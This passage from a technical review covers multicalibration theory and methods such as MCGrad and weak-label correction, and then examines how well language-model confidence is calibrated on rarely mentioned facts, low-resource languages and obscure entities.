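The algorithm also skips any interval that holds less than a share $\alpha\lambda$ of a group's members. With $\alpha=\lambda=0.05$, it ignores intervals with less than 0.25% of the group. If a region with 0.2% of the population has distinctive predictions but isn't listed as a group, the algorithm could skip it completely. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration may not provide meaningful guarantees when there are too few examples from a group.

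They also prove that multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly, but the bound is loose. It allows the squared error to rise by up to $6\alpha$, which is 0.30 for $\alpha=0.05$, while predicting 50% for everyone gives a squared error of at most 0.25.

### From $\varepsilon^{-2}$ to $\varepsilon^{-3}$

How many cases multicalibration needs at best was an open question until *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settled it, up to logarithmic factors, for a common measure of error. For a group $g$, this measure adds up the errors at each prediction $v$:

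$$\mathrm{Err}(g)=\sum_v\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{X\in g,\ f(X)=v\}\,(v-Y)\big]\Big|.$$

The multicalibration error is the largest $\mathrm{Err}(g)$ in the collection. A developer needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ cases to reduce it to $\varepsilon$, and no method can do this with substantially fewer in the worst case. Ordinary calibration needs only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$, because a model can predict the overall frequency for everyone. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

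| Task or method | Scaling | Cases at $\varepsilon=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 400 |
| Multicalibration, best possible | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 8,000 |
| Multicalibration, several methods from 2022 and 2023 | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 160,000 |
| Multicalibration, original algorithm | $\varepsilon^{-7}$ | 1.28 billion |

The proof of the lower bound uses about $1/\varepsilon$ equally common inputs, which is 20 for $\varepsilon=0.05$. Their true probabilities rise in steps, but each step is slightly higher or lower than expected, and the learner has to infer which from data. The proof uses a small collection of groups chosen so that these differences can't average out, so a multicalibrated model has to get nearly every step right. Estimating one probability to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 400 cases, so estimating all 20 takes roughly 8,000.

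The gap between $\varepsilon^{-2}$ and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ disappears if the number of groups stays fixed as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With $G$ groups, there are at most $2^G$ combinations of membership, and a model can predict the observed frequency for each one. This takes about $2^G\varepsilon^{-2}$ cases. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is 3,200 cases for three groups and about 410,000 for ten, compared with $\varepsilon^{-3}=8{,}000$. With ten groups, this method needs fewer than $\varepsilon^{-3}$ cases only when $\varepsilon$ is less than about 0.001.

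The method that reaches $\varepsilon^{-3}$ draws each prediction at random from a distribution, so two identical patients could get different forecasts. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) reports that a more recent method achieves the same rate without randomness.

The number of cases needed rises further if a model predicts several related quantities. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that wants to predict the average length of a patient's stay, its variance and its skewness (how often a stay is much longer than usual). For $k$ such quantities, the number of cases grows as $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$, which gives 3.2 million for these three at $\varepsilon=0.05$. The number of groups adds only a term of about $\varepsilon^{-2}\log|\mathcal{C}|$,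 so a million groups would add roughly 5,500 cases.

### An error limit that small groups always meet

$\mathrm{Err}(g)$ averages over the whole population, counting cases outside the group as zero. As with ECE, a group with 0.2% of cases can contribute at most 0.002, so any forecasts for that group would meet an error limit of $\varepsilon=0.05$.

Ruling out an error of 20 percentage points in that group requires $\varepsilon$ below 0.0004, which puts $\varepsilon^{-3}$ above 15 billion cases. That figure is for the hardest possible collection of groups. Checking one region takes far fewer, with 864 labelled cases giving a 2-point margin.

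The original definition avoids this weighting by limiting the error relative to the group's own size, which is also why it needs a minimum group size. It therefore excludes very small groups. The other definition includes them but doesn't require their forecasts to be accurate, so neither definition removes the need for labelled cases from the group itself.

### How MCGrad works

Users of the original algorithm have to list the groups. Engineers at Meta often found this difficult, so *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that needs only a list of features, such as age and country.

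MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree sorts cases into a few leaves with a series of yes-or-no tests, then adds a small correction to the log-odds of all the cases in a leaf. The next tree is trained to correct the errors that remain.

The main idea is to give the trees the model's current prediction as a feature. A tree can then create a leaf for women over 80 whose predicted risk is between 0.85 and 0.95. Multicalibration requires calibration within each such combination of a group and a range of predictions. If the average prediction in that leaf is too high, lowering the predictions there reduces the log loss, so ordinary training leads the trees to miscalibrated groups.

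The corrections change the predictions, which may create new errors at the new values. MCGrad therefore works in rounds. If $F_{t-1}$ is the log-odds after the previous round and $f_{t-1}$ the matching probability, round $t$ fits a set of trees $h_t$ and computes

$$F_t(x)=\theta_t\big[F_{t-1}(x)+h_t(x,f_{t-1}(x))\big].$$

Boosting takes deliberately small steps, so the sum tends to fall slightly short. The factor $\theta_t$, usually just above 1, makes up the difference.

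MCGrad decides when to stop by training on one part of the data and measuring log loss on the rest. It stops before the first round that would increase this loss, then retrains on all the data for the same number of rounds. If the first round doesn't help, MCGrad leaves the original model unchanged.

Several rounds are often necessary. MCGrad selected 20 to 35 rounds on four large census data sets. Limiting it to one round more than doubled the multicalibration error on 6 of 11 data sets.

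### Results on public data and at Meta

Tax and colleagues applied MCGrad to logistic regressions on 11 data sets of 11,079 to 3.2 million cases. They measured error with the Kuiper-based metric, which divides each group's error by its expected noise and takes the largest result. They used two collections of groups, one with many automatically generated combinations of features and one with fewer than 15 listed groups per data set. Like MCGrad, discretization-free multicalibration (DFMC) boosts trees, but it needs a list of groups.

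| Method | Average reduction, generated groups | Average reduction, listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| DFMC | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Original algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

MCGrad had a large lead on the generated groups partly because DFMC and the original algorithm correct only the groups on their lists. On the listed groups, DFMC was nearly as good as MCGrad, which had the lowest error on only 5 of the 11 data sets, compared with 10 for the generated groups. MCGrad achieved these results without using the list, so it is useful to a developer who doesn't know which groups matter.

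The gains also depended on the amount of data. MCGrad reduced the error by 93% on a census data set with 3.2 million cases, but by only 4% on credit data with 30,000 cases and 2.8% on medical survey data with 11,079.

Meta then compared MCGrad with Platt scaling in live tests of 27 models. In 24 of them, the MCGrad version did significantly better on the measure Meta uses to choose between versions and replaced the old one. On a second platform with 120 models, MCGrad lowered log loss for 88.7% of models and ECE for 86%. The median improvement in log loss was 1.4%, but ECE rose by at least 7.6% for a tenth of the models. Tax and colleagues examined some of the worst results and attributed most of them to mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data.

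These production results measure performance over all cases. They are good evidence that MCGrad is useful at scale, but say little about rare inputs.

### The smallest group a tree can isolate

MCGrad's default settings prevent it from giving a very small region its own leaf. Every leaf must contain at least 160 training cases, and the sum of $f(x)(1-f(x))$ over those cases must be at least 20. The second rule requires more cases when predictions are close to 0 or 1.

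| Current prediction | Cases needed in a leaf | Training cases needed if the region holds 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 | 80,000 |
| 0.9 | about 222 | 111,000 |
| 0.01 | about 2,020 | 1.01 million |

The second rule is useful because, among 160 cases with a true risk of 1%, there is a 20% chance that the event never happens. A tree could then lower the log loss by pushing the forecast towards zero, which would be badly wrong for new cases. With 2,020 cases, the event almost always happens at least once.

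The drawback is that small regions have to share a leaf with other cases. Suppose a leaf contains 20 cases from a rare region, where the model is right 70% of the time, and 202 ordinary cases, where it is right 90% of the time. The model's confidence is 0.90 on all of them. Its average accuracy in the leaf is 88.2%, so the trees would lower the confidence by less than two points, although the rare cases need a reduction of 20 points.

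The minimum applies to each tree, and MCGrad adds up the corrections from many trees. A region where several large groups overlap can therefore receive a larger correction than any single leaf would give it. This works if the groups' errors add up on the log-odds scale, but not if the error appears only where the groups overlap.

The decision to stop also depends mostly on common inputs. Correcting even a large error in a region with 0.2% of cases barely lowers the overall log loss, so slightly worse predictions elsewhere would outweigh the improvement.

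The Kuiper-based metric also gives little weight to errors in small groups, so MCGrad could reduce the metric substantially without improving any forecast in the rare region.

### Is a special algorithm necessary?

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) raise the strongest doubts about these methods in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two language and two image data sets. For each data set they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as seniors or Black women. They tested the original algorithm and a newer family based on game theory, and compared both with standard recalibration and with simply training the model on all the available data.

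Their main measure was the largest calibration error in any group, computed with a smoothed version of ECE. The results for MEPS, a survey of medical expenses, were typical of tabular data.

| Model | No correction | Original algorithm | Game-theoretic algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
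| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

Neither multicalibration algorithm significantly improved the first three models, which were already fairly well calibrated. The last three did improve, but their identical scores of 0.104 are suspicious. The original algorithm also reached the same accuracy, 83.5%, whichever model it started from. This is most likely because the selected setting used all the training data for the correction and left none for the model. About 17% of the people in this survey belong to the positive class, so always predicting "no" would be right 83% of the time.

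The gains were at most 0.01 for well-calibrated models on three other tabular data sets. On mortgage data they were 0.03 to 0.07, but choosing the lowest group error lowered the neural network's accuracy by about two percentage points. The lowest group error required reserving 40% of the training data for the correction, compared with 10% for the highest accuracy.

Multicalibration helped more with images and text, where there was more data. The original algorithm reduced the largest group error in five of six experiments, including from 0.07 to 0.02 for a network applied to tissue images. On a collection of online comments, it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying standard recalibration first, since it is quick and has no settings to tune.

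Their study excluded every group with less than 0.5% of the data because the algorithms tend to overfit on smaller ones, so it doesn't show that rare groups are well calibrated without a special correction. Even the groups they kept could be small. In MEPS, 0.5% is about 55 people, only some of whom are in the test set. With a risk of 17%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average gap of about 4 percentage points between predicted and observed rates in a group of 55. This noise keeps the largest measured group error above zero even when calibration is perfect, which makes a real improvement harder to see.

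### Replies from later work

Tax and colleagues say their results contradict two of these findings. In their tests, isotonic regression was rarely competitive with MCGrad, and MCGrad improved log loss by 10.4% on average instead of sacrificing performance.

The two studies disagree less than this suggests. Both found little improvement on the medical survey and the credit data. Much of MCGrad's advantage comes from census data sets with between 600,000 and 3.2 million cases, while the largest tabular data set in the earlier study had 200,000. MCGrad also started from logistic regressions, which boosted trees can improve by fitting patterns the regressions miss, apart from any effect on calibration. Tax and colleagues tried only four settings for the original algorithm, although Hansen and colleagues had found it very sensitive to its settings. Together, the results suggest that multicalibration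 is worth trying when there is a lot of data and the model has clear errors in large groups.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon suggest why the earlier results were disappointing. Most multicalibration algorithms sort predictions into intervals in every iteration and correct each interval separately. Corrections are unreliable for intervals with few cases, and the damage from a poorly chosen interval width may grow with each iteration. Their method, augmented feature boosting, generalises MCGrad's approach. Each iteration uses the previous prediction as a feature, and the algorithm rounds the predictions only once, at the end.

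They prove that this final rounding is necessary, because without it tiny differences between predictions can make the calibration error arbitrarily large. They also prove that the result is multicalibrated for every group in the collection, provided the model class used in each round can shift any group's predictions within any interval. Earlier theory for MCGrad gave a guarantee only for the average over groups, so the error in one group could still be large.

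The method still needs data, because a model class that can make such specific corrections is more complex and needs more cases to avoid overfitting. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon say that their approach shifts the burden of discretization rather than eliminating it, and that it doesn't necessarily improve on the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ of standard boosting. Their error measure also weights each group by its size, so it too guarantees little about very small groups.

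### Enlarging small groups with weak labels

A small group with too few labelled cases may still have many cases with partial information. For example, a hospital might have a registry of patients with a confirmed disease and a large archive of people whose status is unknown. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to estimate and correct multicalibration error from such data.

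Let $\pi$ be the share of the whole population with the disease, and let $S_v$ be the members of group $S$ with predictions near $v$. The estimate rests on the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{X\in S_v\}(Y-f(X))\big]=\pi\,P(X\in S_v\mid Y=1)-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{X\in S_v\}f(X)\big].$$

The first term on the right requires only confirmed patients, and the second requires only unlabelled records.

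Suppose 2% of people have the disease. A registry has 5,000 confirmed patients, of whom 50 (1%) are women over 80 with diabetes. This group makes up 2,000 (0.2%) of a million unlabelled records, and the model predicts a 5% risk for everyone in the group. The first term is $0.02\times0.01=0.0002$ and the second is $0.002\times0.05=0.0001$. Dividing the difference by the group's share, 0.002, gives an error of 5 percentage points, so the group's true risk is about 10%.

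The standard error of that estimate is about 1.4 points, the same as a random sample of about 440 labelled women from the group would give. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 confirmed patients, so enlarging the archive would hardly reduce it.

Futami and Ishida derive similar formulas for two other kinds of weak labels. One uses two unlabelled samples with different, known proportions of positive cases. The other uses only positive cases, each with a known probability of being positive. They also adapt the find-and-correct algorithm, which needs about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ cases from each source. But with $\varepsilon=0.05$, it corrects only errors above 0.0375 on the population scale, so it would miss the error of 0.0001 in the example. A developer who cares about that group would do better to apply the formula to it directly.

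In tests on four tabular data sets, estimates from weak labels were mostly close to those from full labels. The method based on known probabilities was the exception, probably because another model had to estimate those probabilities. Corrections based on weak labels often reduced multicalibration error, especially for models that were also trained on weak labels and started with larger errors. Platt scaling was also competitive, as in the study by Hansen and colleagues.

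The weak-label approach depends heavily on $\pi$. If 3% of people had the disease instead of 2%, the estimated risk for the group would be 15% instead of 10%, and no amount of registry data would reveal the mistake. The confirmed patients must also be a random sample of everyone with the disease. If doctors test women over 80 with diabetes twice as often as other people, the registry will contain too many of them, and the estimated risk could be up to twice the true risk.

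## Language models on rarely mentioned facts

For a language model, support means how often a fact, person, language or kind of task appeared in its training text. Einstein's birthday may have appeared thousands of times and a local councillor's once, yet questions about the two look almost the same.

Outsiders can seldom count these appearances, because most developers don't publish their training text. OLMo's developers do. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) counts names in OLMo's data, then applies the same counts to Llama and Qwen models, although outsiders don't know how much those models' training data overlaps with OLMo's. For most models, researchers use proxies such as monthly views of a Wikipedia page, the number of languages in which Wikipedia covers a person, or a language's share of web pages. These proxies measure fame, which corresponds only roughly to how often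 something appears in the training text.

### Token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement

A language model's confidence in an answer can mean several things. One is the probability the model gave to the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). This takes little computation if the developer reveals the token probabilities, but it depends on wording, since a model may split its probability between "New York" and "NYC". Another is stated confidence, a figure such as "90%" that the model writes when asked. A third is agreement, the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer.

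How certain a model's answer looks and how consistently the model repeats it can differ for the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the correct date is in autumn. Each reply looked certain, but the disagreement between them showed that the model was guessing.

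One can also measure a model's confidence by asking it whether its answer is correct and reading the probability of the token "True". *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports that this probability is consistently better calibrated than stated confidence. A finding about one measure of confidence therefore may not hold for another.

### The Good-Turing estimate

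A training text can be used to estimate how much it leaves out. Suppose it has $N$ mentions of people's birthdays, drawn independently from everything people write on the subject. A mention removed at random would be new to a reader of the rest if it was the only one about that person. The share of mentions that are the only one about a person therefore estimates the chance that the next mention will be about someone new.

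In symbols, if birthday $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being the next one mentioned, the expected share of single mentions is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1} \;\approx\; \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N},$$

and the right-hand side is the chance that the next mention is of a birthday not yet seen. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's. Its error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, however the $p_i$ are distributed.

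The estimate is a share of mentions, not of people. If a text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those are the only mention of a person's birthday, about 20% of future mentions will concern someone whose birthday never appeared in the text.

### From unseen facts to errors

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turn this estimate into a lower bound on how often a model generates false statements. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no rule can predict. A model trained to imitate its text will state birthdays for people it has not seen about as often as the text's source does. Nearly all of these birthdays will be wrong, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one.

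Kalai and colleagues later gave a more general proof that uses a true-or-false test. Half of the test statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and the model accepts any statement to which it assigns a probability above $1/364$. The model cannot distinguish true dates from false ones for people it never saw, so it gets half of those statements wrong whichever dates it accepts. If 20% of the statements concern such people, it is wrong on at least 10% of the test.

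Each kind of mistake implies false output. A falsehood that the model accepts is one that it also generates with noticeable probability. If it rejects a true statement, it has given that statement too little probability, and the missing probability has to go somewhere, mostly to falsehoods. Since each kind of statement makes up only half of the test, adding the two gives

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{test error} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

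where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false answers to a question. The term $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability of those statements in the training distribution.

For arbitrary facts, the bound becomes

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

with 99% probability, where $s$ is the share of single mentions. With 100 million mentions, $s = 0.20$ and $|E| = 364$, the error rate is at least 18% minus $\delta$. With 10,000 mentions the third term alone is 0.90, so the bound says nothing. The bound also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. A model's error rate will be higher if its users mostly ask about obscure people.

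The argument does not apply to many facts. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors on sums, which follow rules, or on the titles of published articles, which usually appear more than once. Their simplest bound also assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption the bound becomes uninformative for a large enough corpus. The assumption suits birthdays better than birthplaces, because a surname may be a clue to where someone was born.

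Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on small models whose training data they controlled. In simple models that predict each item from the previous one, trained on 10,000 film facts, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to 50% as the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%. They then fine-tuned larger models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training made one of these models, T5-Small, less calibrated in the sense of the theorem, but cut its false statements by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10%. The experiments are stronger evidence for the link between single mentions and errors than for repetition as a remedy.

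### Why abstaining escapes the bound

A model can avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" about people it never saw. Suppose it does so for the 20% of questions about unseen birthdays and gets the rest right, and that the training text never contains "I don't know". The model's accepted statements then have a total probability of 1 under the model but only 0.8 under the training distribution, so $\delta$ is 0.2 and the bound falls to zero.

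This model is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, because its output no longer imitates its training text. It can still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, for example if its stated confidence is 99% for the answers it does give and 99% of them are right. A model that guesses a random date for every unseen person and states a confidence of 0.3% is also calibrated in the ordinary sense, even though it is almost always wrong. The theorem is therefore about how often a model generates falsehoods, and it doesn't rule out accurate confidence on rare facts.

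Kalai and colleagues attribute some of the guessing that remains after later training to the way tests are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 0.3% chance of being right improves the expected score. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. With $t = 0.9$, the deduction is 9 points, and answering improves the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

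Some newer models appear to give less information about obscure subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared 600 entities in three bands of popularity. GPT-5.4 produced 39% of the known facts about entities in the most popular band and 24% in the least popular, but the share of its statements that were correct fell only from 79% to 76%. DeepSeek V3.2 also became less accurate, with its share of correct statements falling from 63% to 51%. The pattern also depends on the task. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which evaluated longer texts, the earlier GPT-5 scored 0.74 to 0.88 for factual accuracy on popular entities and 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones.

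### Confidence on common and rare facts

Two 2023 studies, by Mallen and colleagues and by Kandpal and colleagues, established that language models answer more accurately about things their training text mentions often. Calibration on rarely mentioned facts depends on whether the models' confidence falls as much as their accuracy.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent measurement. It uses PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, and compares the third whose answers had the most Wikipedia views with the third whose answers had the fewest. The models stated their confidence and had to give a best guess whenever they first declined to answer.

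| Model | Facts | Wrong answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Common | 40% | 0.073 |
| GPT-5 mini | Rare | 70% | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o mini | Common | 46% | 0.264 |
| GPT-4o mini | Rare | 79% | 0.479 |

Each third has about 4,750 questions, so chance could account for only about 0.02 of these errors if the answers were sorted into ten bins. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but GPT-4o mini was right on only 21% of the rare questions. Underconfidence can't add more than 21 points to its ECE of 48, so more than half of the error must be overconfidence. The newer model was far better calibrated in both groups, but its error nearly tripled on rare facts.

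Zong and colleagues then offered the models a reward for declining to answer and added principles about honesty to the prompt. GPT-5 mini's error rate on the rare questions it answered fell from 65% to 53%. But its stated confidence on those answers became less accurate, with ECE rising from 0.222 to 0.251, probably because many of the remaining mistakes were made with high confidence.

Stated confidence may not change with rarity at all. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the products that models recommended existed in Amazon's catalogue. For users whose target product was popular, 52% of a Mistral model's recommendations existed, compared with 28% for users with the least popular targets. A Claude model's rate fell from 50% to 40%. Average confidence hardly changed, and ECE in the unpopular group reached 0.588 for Mistral and 0.349 for Claude.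 Across 48 settings, filtering out low-confidence recommendations reduced the share of non-existent products by at most 1.65 percentage points.

Larger models may rank their answers by confidence more accurately. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) asked models to diagnose very rare diseases, then measured how often a random correct answer had higher stated confidence than a random wrong one. The figure was 51% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where chance would give 50%, but 78% for a 14-billion-parameter model and 91% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Few of the answers were correct, so these figures are uncertain.

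### Famous wrong answers

The popularity of a model's answer can matter as much as the popularity of the correct answer. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, tested six models on up to 10,964 questions about film directors, 2,157 about singers and 13,309 about basketball players' birthplaces. They measured confidence by averaging token probabilities.

When a model was wrong about a film or a song, its confidence tended to be higher if Wikipedia articles often mentioned the wrong answer together with that film or song. For example, a film's producer is a plausible wrong answer to a question about its director. With other kinds of popularity held constant, the correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66. The correlation disappeared for basketball, where players and cities rarely appear together. On the basketball questions, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) repeatedly gave a small set of well-known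 places as answers, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct.

The claim that wrong answers are more famous than right ones has weaker support. It clearly holds for birthplaces, but when ChatGPT named the wrong film director, that person was typically much less famous than the real one, with articles in a median of 5 Wikipedia language editions compared with 21.

Adding popularity to the confidence estimate reduced average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254 and ECE from 0.356 to 0.050. These are averages over all questions. A correction based on popularity, like one based on density, has to treat two equally obscure facts alike, even if the model knows only one of them.

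*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a more extreme result for multiple-choice questions. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59, but accuracy was 45% when the model chose an obscure name and 3% when it chose a famous one. Accuracy could be that low only if the famous options were rarely correct, so the size of the gap partly reflects how the questions were written.

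Errors about popular subjects may be harder to detect than errors about rare ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal state mainly reflects whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. For the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were errors that involved no such recall. For the most popular subjects, 14% were errors that drew on real associations and resembled correct recall. This fits one of Zong and colleagues' results, that GPT-4o mini was better at declining questions it would get wrong when those questions were about rare facts.

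Detecting an error doesn't reveal the correct answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident mistakes by the model Mistral-7B and ranked all possible first tokens by probability. The correct answer's first token had a median rank of 42 for obscure facts and 6 for common ones. Asking the model again would rarely produce the right answer to an obscure question, but recalibration could still lower its confidence in the wrong answer.

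### Languages with little text

A whole language can be a low-support region. Comparing languages gives a cleaner test than comparing levels of popularity, because researchers can ask the same question in several languages.

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models on 25,626 matched items in 14 languages. The models choose between options, for example to decide whether a request is harmful. The table shows changes from English in percentage points, averaged over the models. The last column shows the accuracy of accepted answers when each model used the confidence threshold that gives 95% accuracy in English.

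| Language | Accuracy | Confidence | Right answers above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

On average, confidence fell about half as far as accuracy, so accepted errors were twice as common in Tamil as in English. Eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7.

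These figures probably understate the problem, because language models translated about a fifth of the non-English items. On one reading test, accuracy in Tamil was 15.3 points below English when humans translated the items, but only 6.2 points below when machines did.

Scarcity doesn't always lead to overconfidence. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. LLaMA3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in 14 other languages, where it was mostly underconfident. Aya, which was designed for many languages, was overconfident in every language tested, including English. Qwen3's ECE was nearly the same in English (12.1%) as in the other languages (13.7%), and Olmo3's was slightly worse in English.

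On a second test with 122 languages, LLaMA3's Brier score was generally worse for languages with a smaller share of web pages (a rank correlation of −0.59). But results for individual languages can be misleading. LLaMA3's ECE in Yoruba was only 8.2%, although its accuracy of 27.4% was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Chinese has plenty of web text, but LLaMA3's ECE in it was 41.9% and its accuracy was below chance, which suggests a problem other than scarce data.

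Labelled examples in the language help. Du and colleagues found that a threshold chosen using 50 examples gave 93.7% accuracy on new items, and one chosen using 500 gave 94.9%. Setting a separate temperature for each language with 500 examples reduced ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%, whereas the English temperature overcorrected and left the models 2.1 points underconfident. Higher thresholds also reduce the share of answers accepted. Reaching 95% accuracy in Tamil meant accepting 60% of answers, compared with 85% in English.

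### Few-shot recalibration

Labelling 500 examples for every narrow subject is often impractical. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, train a second model to predict the correction from about 20 unlabelled questions. The second model is meant to infer the subject from the questions and apply what it has learned about the first model's reliability on different subjects.

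The second model outputs a precision curve, which gives the share of correct answers among those above each confidence threshold. To train it, Li and colleagues create 20,000 artificial domains by randomly mixing labelled questions from known domains, such as the 57 subjects of the exam collection MMLU. They compute the true curve for each mixture, which might be 80% biology and 20% history. The second model receives 20 unlabelled questions from a mixture and learns to predict its curve at ten thresholds. The training loss weights overestimates five times as heavily as underestimates, because overestimates lead users to trust wrong answers.

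The table shows the average ECE on new mixtures. The last column uses each mixture's true curve, so it shows the best result this kind of correction could achieve.

| Model and questions | No correction | One temperature for all domains | Few-shot recalibration | True curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM2-Large, MMLU | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| LLaMA-65B, MMLU | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.074 | 0.016 |
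| PaLM2-Large, XNLI | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.011 |

Few-shot recalibration achieved between 19% and 38% of the possible improvement. It used patterns from thousands of labelled questions in other domains, and it did better than fitting a temperature to the same 20 target-domain questions with their answers. Fitting a temperature this way raised PaLM2-Large's ECE on MMLU to 0.079.

The domains share one learned link between how a question looks and how reliable the model is. The 20 questions contain no information about whether the model answers them correctly, so two domains with similar questions but different accuracy get the same curve. For instance, a recalibrator that has learned that a model does well on American law could assign the same high confidence to answers about the law of a small country that the training text barely covers. The user could detect this error only with labelled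 answers from the new domain.

Li and colleagues tested domains that were absent from training, but not very unfamiliar ones. XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, has 150 domains, one for each combination of 10 genres and 15 languages, and they held out ten. Each genre has 15 domains and each language has 10, so every genre still appeared in training and at most one language could have been missing. On the held-out domains, the method found a threshold with at least 90% precision in 74% of mixtures, compared with 63% for a single shared curve. This is evidence that the method transfers to new combinations of familiar genres and languages, but it doesn't show how the method would perform on a subject unlike any in the training set.

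### Later methods without labels

*Thermometer* (2024), from the same month, also trains one auxiliary model on many tasks to calibrate a language model on new ones. Several later methods avoid training on labelled domains. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses the model as it was before post-training, the stage that makes it follow instructions and often makes it overconfident. Earlier work of this kind fitted a temperature only to questions on which the versions before and after post-training agree. *SupportCal* (2026) found that including some questions on which they disagree can improve calibration, and had a lower average ECE in nearly all its tests on medical and mathematical questions.

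These methods rely on another model instead of labels. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) states that this reference model must already be approximately calibrated. That is doubtful for rarely mentioned facts when the reference is an earlier version of the same model, because both versions learned from the same few mentions.

Other methods train a confidence signal in one domain and use it in another. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a companion model on mathematics and reports that the companion's advantage over rival methods grew on factual questions. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fitted Platt scaling on one data set and applied it to others. This correction sometimes beat one fitted on the new data, but only when the model erred in the same direction on both data sets. A correction learned where a model is overconfident would worsen calibration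 in a language where the model is underconfident, as LLaMA3 mostly was outside English.
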